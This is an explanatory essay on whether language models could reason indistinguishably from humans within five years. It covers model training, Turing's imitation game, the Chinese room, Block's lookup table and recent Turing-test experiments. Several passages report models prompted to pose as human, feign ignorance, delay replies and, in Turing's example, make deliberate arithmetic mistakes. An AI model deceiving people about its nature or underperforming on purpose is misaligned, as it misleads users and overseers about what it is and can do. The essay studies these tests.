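# Could Language Models Reason Indistinguishably from Humans Within Five Years?

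## What does the question ask?

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. Since late 2024, the leading models have written out intermediate steps before they answer, which has made them much better at mathematics, programming and science. The question asks whether such systems could, within five years, reason so well that people cannot tell them from other people. Alan Turing raised an early version of this question in 1950, when he proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages and tries to tell a machine from a human. The modern version contains four vague terms ("current" models, "higher-order" reasoning, "indistinguishable" and "five years"), and two people can disagree about the answer merely because they define them differently.

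### How a language model is made

The network consists of layers of simple units, joined by connections whose strengths are set by numbers called weights. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, whose attention mechanism identifies which earlier words matter most to the current one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages, of which pre-training uses the most computation, taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

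In pre-training the model works through an enormous body of text in the form of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the quantity that training maximises:

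J(θ) = Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁ ; θ)

Here xₜ is the token at position t and θ stands for all the weights. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, that position adds log 0.9, about −0.1, to the total. If it gave the right token a probability of 0.01, the position adds about −4.6, so confident mistakes lower the total sharply. The cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity, is the negative of this total divided by the number of tokens, and a lower loss is better.

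Training a model to predict the next word can reward reasoning, but it can also reward shortcuts. Given the text "the train left at 9.40 and took 35 minutes, so it arrived at", a model can get the next words right by doing the sum, by having seen the same sentence in training, or by guessing a common arrival time, and the formula rewards all three equally. *RLP* (2025) credits next-token prediction with teaching models grammar, meaning and context in ways that carry over to many other tasks. Much of the dispute is about how much of what carries over is reasoning and how much is shortcuts.

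Pre-training produces a base model, which does little more than continue text. Given a question, it may write five more questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, which is called instruction tuning. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write responses that the second network scores highly. The model therefore learns to write responses that people like, which are not always correct.

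Reinforcement learning on checkable problems scores responses with a rule instead of human taste. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes a rule-based function that sets the reward by comparing the model's response with a reference answer. For each question, this function might return 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, and training raises the average reward over many questions. The method suits mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. In its basic form, it doesn't score the steps that led to the answer, but models still learn to write long workings because these more often lead to a correct one. A model trained this way is called a reasoning model, and the working it writes is called its chain of thought.

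Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark as night in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then explained line by line why it fits, even though sugar is white. A reasoning model went through the clues first, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly chose the coffee bean. Just before choosing it, however, the model wrote that the pencil and the candle "seem to fit well", for a reason that counts against them. A chain of thought can evidently help a model reach an answer even when some of the reasoning in it is faulty.

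Most companies keep the details of this process private, but *Olmo 3* (2025) releases every stage, including the worked examples, the preference pairs and the problems for reinforcement learning, so that outsiders can trace a model's reasoning back to the data behind it.

People seldom use a language model on its own. Companies surround it with software that supplies tools, memory and context, usually called scaffolding, or a harness in tests. An agent is a model running in a loop inside such software. It plans a step, uses a tool such as a web browser, takes in the result and plans again. Any comparison with people therefore tests a model plus its harness, and the same model may do well in one harness and badly in another.

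### Which models count as current

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and that month it led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Its knowledge ends in June 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). If "current language models" means these exact weights, the answer for 2031 is more or less the answer for today, because deployed models do not learn from use. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) notes that commercial assistants overwhelmingly keep their weights frozen and rely on memory held in the context. Praising a good reply in a chat does not change the model, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news outlet Transformer. More computing time per answer can still improve the results from the same weights. But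 in 2031 the model would lack information about the previous five years unless somebody supplied it, and a judge could quickly use that to identify it.

On the disputed reading, the question is whether today's design and training methods, scaled up, could produce such reasoning. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) states this reading most clearly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques in use mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that OpenAI saw appear as log-perplexity fell. GPT-2 wrote coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 picked up tasks from a few examples. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, held fluent conversations, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use a chain of thought productively. Strong results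 in mathematics and cybersecurity came below 0.8. Pachocki adds that it was not obvious beforehand which ability would appear at which value.

"Scaled up" has to include more reinforcement learning as well as better prediction, or it leaves out most of what separated the models of 2025 from those of 2023. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that OpenAI's perplexity figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, and pre-training began to improve again only with GPT-5.3. Raschka (2026) takes the same figures as support for the view in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The figures should be read with some care, because OpenAI measured them on a small set of held-out data and a change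 in how a model splits text into tokens can shift the score.

Systems with new components are a separate case, and researchers discuss lasting memory most. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares a present-day model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. The model has what it learned in training and what fits into the current session, but it loses the session's contents when the session ends. Further training on new material tends to damage what the model already knew, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The paper proposes a periodic "sleep", in which the model first transfers recent knowledge from fast-changing parts of the network into newly opened, more stable ones, and then practises on material it generates itself.

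*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* compares two ways of retaining knowledge over ten long software-development sessions. Repeatedly compacting the conversation, the usual method in coding assistants, retained 36.8% of the knowledge after three cycles, while consolidating it into the model's weights retained 80.4%.

Opinions differ on how soon such methods will work in practice. Transformer reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a major bottleneck that would last for years, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought the problem was easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. There is little sign of one so far. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, from late October 2026, still describes deployed models as largely static.

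Counting these systems as "current" makes the claim easier to meet, because a judge could no longer expose them by returning a week later and asking what they remember. It also admits anything else invented before 2032. If a machine with a new kind of memory succeeded, we still wouldn't know whether today's design was enough. The boundary is blurred because a harness can already save notes for a model between sessions. One workable criterion is whether the model's weights change with use.

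### What makes reasoning higher-order

Higher-order reasoning requires more than recalling the capital of Peru, which takes little or no reasoning, or concluding that Socrates is mortal, which takes a single inference. The term covers several abilities, and a reasoner may have some without the others.

One is understanding relations between relations. "The dog chased the cat" describes a relation between two animals, while "the cat hid because the dog chased it" describes a causal relation between two events. A story in which a drought causes a famine and the famine causes a revolt resembles one in which a leak causes a short circuit and the short circuit causes a fire. The two stories have no objects in common, so a reader has to match their chains of causes to see the likeness. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) tested this ability with a source story and two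 candidates. GPT-3 and human participants both preferred the candidate that shared the source's higher-order relations over the one that matched only its simpler relations.

Nested beliefs are beliefs about other beliefs. For example, Ben knows about his surprise party but acts surprised so that Anna will keep thinking he doesn't. Psychologists test the ability to reason about such beliefs with the Strange Stories, which are short tales of deception, irony and misunderstanding. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) gave these stories to both people and GPT models in *Beyond pass or fail*.

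A student who gets a negative length halfway through a geometry problem and goes back to look for the mistake is monitoring her own reasoning. This ability also includes knowing what one's own judgement was based on. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5 was good at telling human text from machine text, but the reasons it gave only partly matched the features that predicted its choices.

Long planning is needed for tasks such as moving a small firm's accounts to a new system over three months and rearranging everything when a supplier drops out in week five. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still counted it among the weak points of agents, which lost track of their progress and could fail when a pop-up advertisement appeared. Researchers track a related ability with the time horizon, though its figures go out of date within months. The time horizon is the length of task a model completes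 at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

### Indistinguishable to whom

The least demanding standard is that a lay judge cannot tell the machine from a person. In a three-party Turing test, the judge questions a person and a machine at the same time and must say which is the person. If judges do no better than chance, the machine is indistinguishable to those judges in conversations of that length. An expert with hours to spare is much harder to fool, because she can invent a problem on the spot, return to a remark from two hours earlier, or keep challenging an argument until it fails.

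The strictest standard is that no observer, however skilled, could tell a machine's text from a person's. Zhao and colleagues distinguish this case, in which machine and human outputs have the same distribution and the text contains no trace of its source, from cases in which a trace exists but the judge misses it. If an ideal judge sees one text, equally likely to come from a person or a machine, the judge is right with probability ½ + ½D, where D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one set of texts. The ideal judge has to guess only when D is zero. D may be close to zero for short answers, but small differences add up over a long conversation.

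None of these standards measures only reasoning. A model that proves a hard theorem in seconds reasons at least as well as most people, but its speed would reveal that it is a machine. A model with a persona prompt, meaning instructions to adopt a certain human character and style, may pass as a bored teenager while barely reasoning. It may also get answers right by using cues in the wording, as the horse Clever Hans used cues from the people around him. The strict standard is too strict in one way, since a machine would fail it for making too few typing errors. The standard based on an expert with plenty of time seems to fit a claim about reasoning best, provided that she judges only the arguments.

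Some writers ask whether models have reached human-level intelligence, rather than whether their outputs can be told apart from a human's. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) do this in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes their evidence as a cascade, from adequate conversation, through olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, to revolutionary discoveries, which few humans ever make. They hold that intelligence need not follow the human model. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they also argue that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. Even if they are right, an expert could still be able to tell a model's reasoning from a human's.

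### Five years, and the answers in circulation

The five-year period in the question ends at about the end of 2031. Older five-year forecasts count from their own dates, so one made in 2023 ends in 2028. Bengio and colleagues present scenarios ranging from stagnation to accelerating progress, but these stop at 2030, a year before the period ends.

Chen and colleagues answer that language models have already reached the human level. Others think models will probably reach it within five years, because abilities have kept appearing as models grew and because they expect the remaining gaps to be easier to close than they seem, as Amodei does with continual learning. Sceptics of scaling reply that a system that cannot learn from its own experience lacks something that more scaling will not provide. Some consider the question badly posed because, as Zhao and colleagues warn, a judge's failure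 to identify the machine may reveal more about the judge than about the machine.

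## Would passing Turing's test show that a machine reasons?

If nobody can tell a machine's conversation from a person's, the machine may be reasoning, or it may be producing the same words in some other way. Philosophers have argued about this since Turing's paper appeared. The paper contains a criterion for passing and a forecast of how well machines would do by about 2000, but the performance it forecasts is well short of the criterion.

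### The game and the forecast

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to answer. Relying on the ordinary meaning of the words would reduce it to an opinion poll, which he considered absurd, so he replaced it with a game. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who knows them only as X and Y and must say which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man plays against the machine, as in the modern three-party test. Turing calls the two players being questioned witnesses.

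Turing's original criterion compares error rates. If interrogators mistake the man for the woman in 30 games out of 100, a machine in his place does as well as he did if they mistake it for the woman equally often. The modern form lacks this baseline, so results are usually compared with chance.

Turing forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. An interrogator who is right 70% of the time can still tell the difference, though not very reliably. A machine could therefore fulfil the forecast and still fail the test. The forecast also covers only average interrogators and five minutes of questioning. Turing supposed that about 10⁹ binary digits of storage (125 megabytes) would be enough.

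Turing restricted the game to text because he wanted to separate a person's intellectual abilities from their physical ones, and because questions and answers can cover almost any subject. In his sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the witness pauses for half a minute and answers 105621 instead of the correct 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the slip, but he writes later that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since perfect accuracy would give it away.

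### From equal conduct to equal credit

Turing never sets out his argument formally. Most of it comes from his reply to Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor who had said in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. By that standard, Turing answered, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to be sure that another man thinks is to be that man. People avoid this difficulty by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". One can reconstruct the argument like this:

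1. Nobody observes another person's thinking directly. We credit other people with thought because of what they say and do.
2. Typed conversation on any subject gives a person enough room to earn that credit. Looks and voice have nothing to do with it.
3. A machine that passes the test converses as a person does.
4. Equal conduct deserves equal credit, unless we know of a difference that matters.
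5. A machine that passes therefore deserves credit for thought, unless we know of such a difference.

Turing did not include the exception in premise 4, but the argument is hard to defend without it. If an examiner discovers that a brilliant candidate was being fed answers through an earpiece, she withdraws the mark, even though the answers are still good. Much of the later debate is about whether machines also get their answers some way other than by reasoning.

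### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, thought that being a program was in itself an important difference. His example was software by Roger Schank that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. People conclude that he didn't eat the hamburger, even though this isn't stated in the story, and Schank's program could do the same.

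Searle imagines following a program by hand to answer questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. He sits in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing and an English rule book that tells him which shapes to hand out in response to others. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and a set of questions, and they take the shapes he hands out as answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

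One common answer, known as the systems reply, is that Searle is only part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes this as a complaint that the thought experiment makes us look at the wrong agent. Searle responds by supposing that he memorises the rules and symbols, does all the work in his head and leaves the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

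A defender can say that his head then contains two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle finds this incredible because, he says, the supposed Chinese system does not know that the story is about hamburgers. He accuses his critics of assuming what is in dispute. But his response does something similar, because it assumes that a man must understand whatever any process inside him understands, which the systems reply denies. Further conversation with the room could not settle the matter, since both sides already agree on how the room would answer.

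Searle accepts behaviour as evidence of a mind. If a robot behaved just like a person, he writes, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute a mind to it, as long as we knew nothing more about it. Once we learned that a formal program accounted for the behaviour, we would stop doing so. We already know this about language models, so on Searle's view, passing Turing's test would not show that a language model understood anything.

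However, Searle has not shown that the room cannot reason. For the room to answer questions about unfamiliar stories as well as a native speaker, its rules must somehow lead from the burnt hamburger and the angry exit to the conclusion that the customer did not eat the meal, and Searle stipulates that they do. Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, also takes Searle's target to be genuine understanding and treats a system's performance on tasks as a separate matter.

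### A table of every conversation

Stored answers are a more serious problem for a claim about reasoning. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that converses perfectly without working anything out. Its programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To keep the character consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and types the next line. After the interrogator's second remark, it does the same with the conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and so on until the hour is over.

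Block says this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies comes from the programmers. He compares it to a man named Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other's board. Jones's moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he is good at chess.

Block accepts that a mind could work differently from ours. If we met Martians who talked and traded with us for years, and then learned that they process information quite differently, it would be chauvinism to conclude that they had never been intelligent. His objection to a table of replies is narrower, that it only plays back thinking somebody else did beforehand.

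The obvious reply is that nobody could build such a table. Take a conversation of only 100 words, and suppose that each word has ten plausible continuations. The number of possible conversations is

10 × 10 × … × 10 (100 times) = 10¹⁰⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if each atom could store a whole conversation, the table would need 10²⁰ such universes. Block discusses a much larger case, in which an hour's conversation has a hundred sentences, each drawn from 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations.

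The table can be smaller because the machine needs only one reply to each remark, so only the interrogator's words have to branch. If these make up half of the 100 words, the table shrinks to 10⁵⁰ entries, about one for every atom in the Earth. But another 100 words of conversation bring it back to 10¹⁰⁰. If a language model with a trillion weights could store one path in each weight, it would cover every possible sequence of the first twelve words.

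The idea behind this reply goes back to Descartes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he held that reason is a universal instrument, whereas a machine needs a specific arrangement of parts for each action. He thought no machine could in practice have enough of these arrangements to handle every situation in life, and concluded that no machine could talk as people do. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) remark in *Can Machines Philosophize?* that language models now appear to do what he called "not conceivable", which is to answer meaningfully whatever anyone says to them. Either the models have some of the general ability he thought this required, or there are more ways to produce such talk than he imagined.

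Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. He is right, because he is attacking the claim that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly, and one conceivable exception is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is. But when an actual machine passes a test, we need to know how it passed, and it can't have used a complete table, because that table would be too large to build.

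The arithmetic shows only that the machine must construct many of its replies from something far more compact than a list. Several methods would meet that condition, so it doesn't follow that the machine reasons as people do. Block suggests a hybrid with a fairly small table and some conversational tricks, which might do as well as most people, since people get bored, misread questions and ramble. Many real interrogators also start with a greeting and ask about the weather or the witness's job, rather than picking words at random from 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities, so a modest stock of replies can cover much of the conversation. Similarly, a language model may have stored the solution to a famous puzzle even though it must compute its answer to an unfamiliar one. The reply from size is therefore strong only when the questions are unusual.

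### Seagulls, cereals and teddy bears

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, the psychologist Robert French (1990) accepts that any machine that passed the test would be intelligent, but he argues that the test would reject almost every other intelligent machine. He imagines an island whose only flying animals are seagulls. Its two philosophers cannot define flight, so they agree to certify a machine as flying only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Their test rightly rejects bullets and soap bubbles, but it also rejects helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds.

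French argues that an interrogator could expose a machine with questions that probe subcognition, his term for the network of unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster just after seeing "bread" than just after seeing "dog". The interrogator could time volunteers on many such pairs the day before, give both witnesses the same task, and pick as the human the one whose times are closer to the volunteers' average. She could also ask the witnesses to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear, or dry leaves as hiding places. People from the same culture give roughly similar ratings without being able to explain them, and French thought that only a machine that had experienced the world as we do could match them.

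He thinks banning such questions would not help, because a test of intelligence has to include drawing analogies and sorting things into categories, which depend on the same associations. Even a person with eyes on their knees would have different associations from ours, and a long enough test would reveal the difference, although nobody thinks the position of the eyes matters to intelligence.

The best answer came from an experiment. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, put some of French's own questions to a program that had no body and no experience of the world, only a search engine covering about 350 million web pages. It measured how strongly two expressions go together:

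score = (pages with both expressions close together) ÷ (pages with the second expression)

To rate "Flugly" as a name, Turney searched for capitalised words beginning with "Flu" near "actress", "accountant" and "bear", with a context word such as "teddy" elsewhere on the page. The scores were 1 in 12,216, 4 in 21,682 and 421 in 508,833. Converted to a scale from 1 to 10, they were 1 for a glamorous actress, 2 for an accountant in a comic film and 10 for a teddy bear, the order French had predicted. Coconut shells were rated 10 as musical instruments, radios 4 and banana peels 1.

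These results are only suggestive. Turney checked them against people only in an informal survey, and he translated the questions into searches himself, so his own associations may have affected the results. The scale also forced the lowest score to 1 and the highest to 10. The actress's rating depended on a single page about an advertising campaign by the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board, where the matching word was "Fluid", so the program gave a human-looking answer for a reason unrelated to how "Flugly" sounds. Turney also did not attempt the task with reaction times. Still, he showed that written text, which language models learn from, contains many of the associations that French thought a machine could get only from living.

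Turney nevertheless agrees with French that the test is too strong, since a truly alien intellect would fail it. French made the same point in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), calling the test "too hard and too anthropocentric" to measure machine intelligence in general. If he is right, we can learn little about a machine's reasoning from its failure, because a model that can prove theorems might still fail by answering a question about banana peels differently than a person would.

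### Gullible judges and a one-sided contest

Others think the test is too easy because people are easy to fool. Block describes a 200-line program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed that everybody had laughed at her, it might respond with a question about whom in particular she was thinking of. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. Block thinks it is silly to judge whether a machine thinks by a test that depends on how gullible its interrogators are.

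He also mentions that the program rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do. This suggests the best reply to the complaint about gullible judges, which is that Turing's criterion allows a harder test, with better interrogators and more time. Turing specified an average interrogator and five minutes of questioning only in his forecast. Gullibility is therefore a good reason to distrust a pass in a short chat with untrained judges, but a weaker reason to distrust a pass under expert questioning.

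The contest is also one-sided, because the human can answer honestly while the machine has to pretend. Turing admits that a man who tried to pass as a machine would do very badly, since his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would expose him at once. He considers it a very strong objection that machines might think quite differently from us, but replies that we need not worry about this if a machine passes anyway. His reply is correct within limits, since it makes passing sufficient for thought but not necessary.

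But a pass partly measures acting, because a model has to hide its speed by waiting or by claiming to have forgotten calculus. It can also avoid questions. The witness who responds to the request for a sonnet by saying it "never could write poetry" sounds perfectly human, but the interrogator learns nothing about whether it could have written one.

### Competence, understanding and consciousness

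Passing the test might be evidence that a machine is competent at reasoning, that it understands, or that it is conscious. Competence at reasoning means reliably working out what follows from given information, on problems new to the system. Understanding, in Searle's sense, requires that words mean something to the system, so that "hamburger" is about hamburgers. Consciousness requires that the system feel something, as Jefferson demanded of a machine that writes sonnets. Turing thought consciousness was a real mystery but saw no need to solve it before answering his question.

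The claim that language models will reason indistinguishably from people within five years is only about competence. Someone could accept it and still agree with Searle that the models understand nothing, or with Jefferson that they feel nothing. Block's table is relevant to competence because it gives right answers without working them out. No real machine could consist entirely of such a table, but one that has memorised part of the test raises the same doubt about that part. Gullible judges matter too, because they may pass a machine that cannot reason. French's objection concerns the opposite mistake, where a machine that can reason fails the test.

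One can express the weight of a pass as a ratio:

R = P(pass, if the machine can reason) ÷ P(pass, if it cannot)

Suppose, for illustration, that a machine that can reason passes a test of five minutes of small talk 60% of the time, and one that cannot passes 40% of the time. R is then 1.5, and someone who thought a machine equally likely to be either kind should raise their estimate that it can reason from 50% to only 60% after a pass. Now suppose an expert questions the witnesses for hours on problems she has just invented. The machine that can reason might pass only 30% of the time, since French's associations or its excessive speed often reveal that it is a machine, but the one that cannot might pass 1% of the time. R is then 30, and the same person should raise their estimate to about 97% after a pass. More machines that can reason fail the harder test, but passing it is much better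 evidence that a machine reasons.

Turing describes questioning of this kind in his reply to Jefferson. He says that oral examiners already use the game, without the second player, to find out whether a student understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the interrogator asks the author of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the interrogator objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison, the witness answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, which Christmas is not. The witness has to answer objections that depend on its earlier replies, and an interrogator who knows poetry can tell a good answer from an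 evasive one. A pass is strong evidence of reasoning when the witness cannot get through the questions without reasoning and the interrogator can recognise it.

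## Have language models passed the Turing test?

Several language models have passed a three-party Turing test in short conversations with members of the public. The models had persona prompts, and most interrogators made small talk instead of asking hard questions. These results are therefore weak evidence about reasoning.

### From ELIZA to GPT-4

People credited ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s, with human qualities so readily that researchers now call this tendency the ELIZA effect. Programs did much worse in organised contests. From 1991 to 2019, the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition, offered a silver medal to any program that fooled half the judges in a three-party game. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reports that no program ever won the medal, in games that lasted from 5 to 25 minutes.

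In 2014, at an event marking sixty years since Turing's death, the organisers announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. Temtsin and colleagues point out that the organisers mistakenly treated Turing's 70% forecast as the pass mark, so the chatbot had to fool only 30% of the judges. Its developers also gave the chatbot the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in a foreign language, which may have made the judges more tolerant of odd grammar and gaps in knowledge.

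Turing tests became much larger with language models. In the online game "Human or Not?", more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either a person or a language model prompted to play a persona. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that players identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% of games against a bot.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, ran the first controlled experiments. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used a two-party version, in which each interrogator talked to one witness for five minutes and then judged whether it was human. Jones and Bergen instructed GPT-4 to play a young person who used slang, made spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and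 real people 67%. GPT-4's result was close to chance but significantly below that of real people. In the published version of the paper, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) added a second group of interrogators, who judged GPT-4o to be human 77% of the time and real people 71%.

In a two-party test, a trusting interrogator can call everyone human. A three-party test prevents this because the interrogator must choose which of two witnesses is human, and can compare the machine directly with a person. Older models did badly in three-party tests. In one experiment, interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten seven-minute games. Temtsin and colleagues ran 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo and no time limit, and only one interrogator mistook the machine for the human. They had excluded people from computer science and philosophy departments, so the interrogators were not experts.

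### The three-party experiment

The best evidence that a model can pass comes from Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (PNAS, May 2026). They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator chatted with a human and a model side by side on a split screen, in messages of up to 300 characters. After at most five minutes, the interrogator judged which was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The analysis covered 1,023 rounds, and a typical conversation contained eight messages.

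The researchers tested three language models and ELIZA. Every language model received a basic prompt, which explained the game and summarised recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, also received a persona prompt, which the researchers had picked after trying five prompts on seven models. Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes the persona prompt. The model was to act as a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, left out full stops and apostrophes, and usually answered in fewer than five words. It was not supposed to know much about the world or pretend to.

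Software also delayed the replies so that the machine could not be identified by its speed. The delay was one second, plus about 0.3 seconds per character of the reply, 0.03 seconds per character of the previous message, and a random pause. A 20-character answer to a 60-character question therefore took at least 1 + 6 + 1.8 = 8.8 seconds.

The table gives the win rates, meaning the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

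| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

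Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be the human in almost three games out of four, and chose LLaMa with the persona about as often as the real person. Both models did much worse without the persona, with interrogators correctly identifying the human in 64% of games against GPT-4.5 and 62% against LLaMa. Those results still met Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time, but failed the stricter standard that they do no better than chance, at least with the undergraduates.

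### Ruling out guesswork

Interrogators may do no better than chance because the machine is convincing or because they aren't paying attention. If everyone clicked at random to collect their payment, even a machine that typed gibberish would win about half its games. A win rate near 50% is therefore meaningful only if the same interrogators can recognise a machine that should be easy to recognise. ELIZA served as that machine, and interrogators picked the real person in 77% of the games against it. Most of them were evidently trying, and the format gave them enough information to tell ELIZA from a person.

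The check doesn't rule out guessing altogether. If some interrogators guessed and the rest always recognised ELIZA, guesses would have to account for 46% of its games to produce its 23% win rate, because guessers would be wrong half the time. That is an upper limit, since some interrogators chose ELIZA because they found it sarcastic or rude and didn't expect an AI to behave that way. Guessing matters most for LLaMa's 56%, which is close to the 50% that random guessing would produce. It can't explain GPT-4.5's 73%, since guesses pull a win rate towards 50%.

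Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment with 205 new online participants and fixed 15-minute games. They used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-5 won 59.3% of its 150 games, LLaMa 55.6% of 151 and ELIZA 16.8% of 95.

GPT-5's result shows how much a sample of this size can tell us. It won 89 games, when guessing would have given it about 75. If interrogators were guessing, the standard error of the win rate, which measures how much it would vary by luck, would be

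√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 150) ≈ 0.041

or 4.1 percentage points. GPT-5 was 9.3 points above 50%, which gives

z = 0.093 ÷ 0.041 ≈ 2.3

Guessing would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 2% of the time. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.593 × 0.407 ÷ 150) ≈ 0.079

or about 8 points, so GPT-5's true win rate probably lies between 51% and 67%. After correcting for having tested more than one hypothesis, Jones and Bergen describe the advantage over real people as only marginally significant. But to pass, GPT-5 only had to avoid falling significantly below 50%, and it clearly did that. For LLaMa the same calculation gives a range of about 48% to 64%, so interrogators may have been slightly better than chance at identifying it.

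Temtsin and colleagues think time limits explain why some models passed. Interrogators have to divide five minutes between two witnesses, which may push them towards simpler questions. They note that the models passed by a narrower margin in the 15-minute games, and ask whether the margin would disappear with no limit.

GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4.5, so only LLaMa can be compared fairly. Among online participants, its win rate fell from 64.7% in the short games to 55.6% in the long ones. With samples of this size, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in nine, so it is only weak evidence of a real decline. The choice of prompt is at least as plausible an explanation for the earlier failures. GPT-4o, which had no persona, lost 79% of its games within five minutes.

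### Small talk, slang and ignorance

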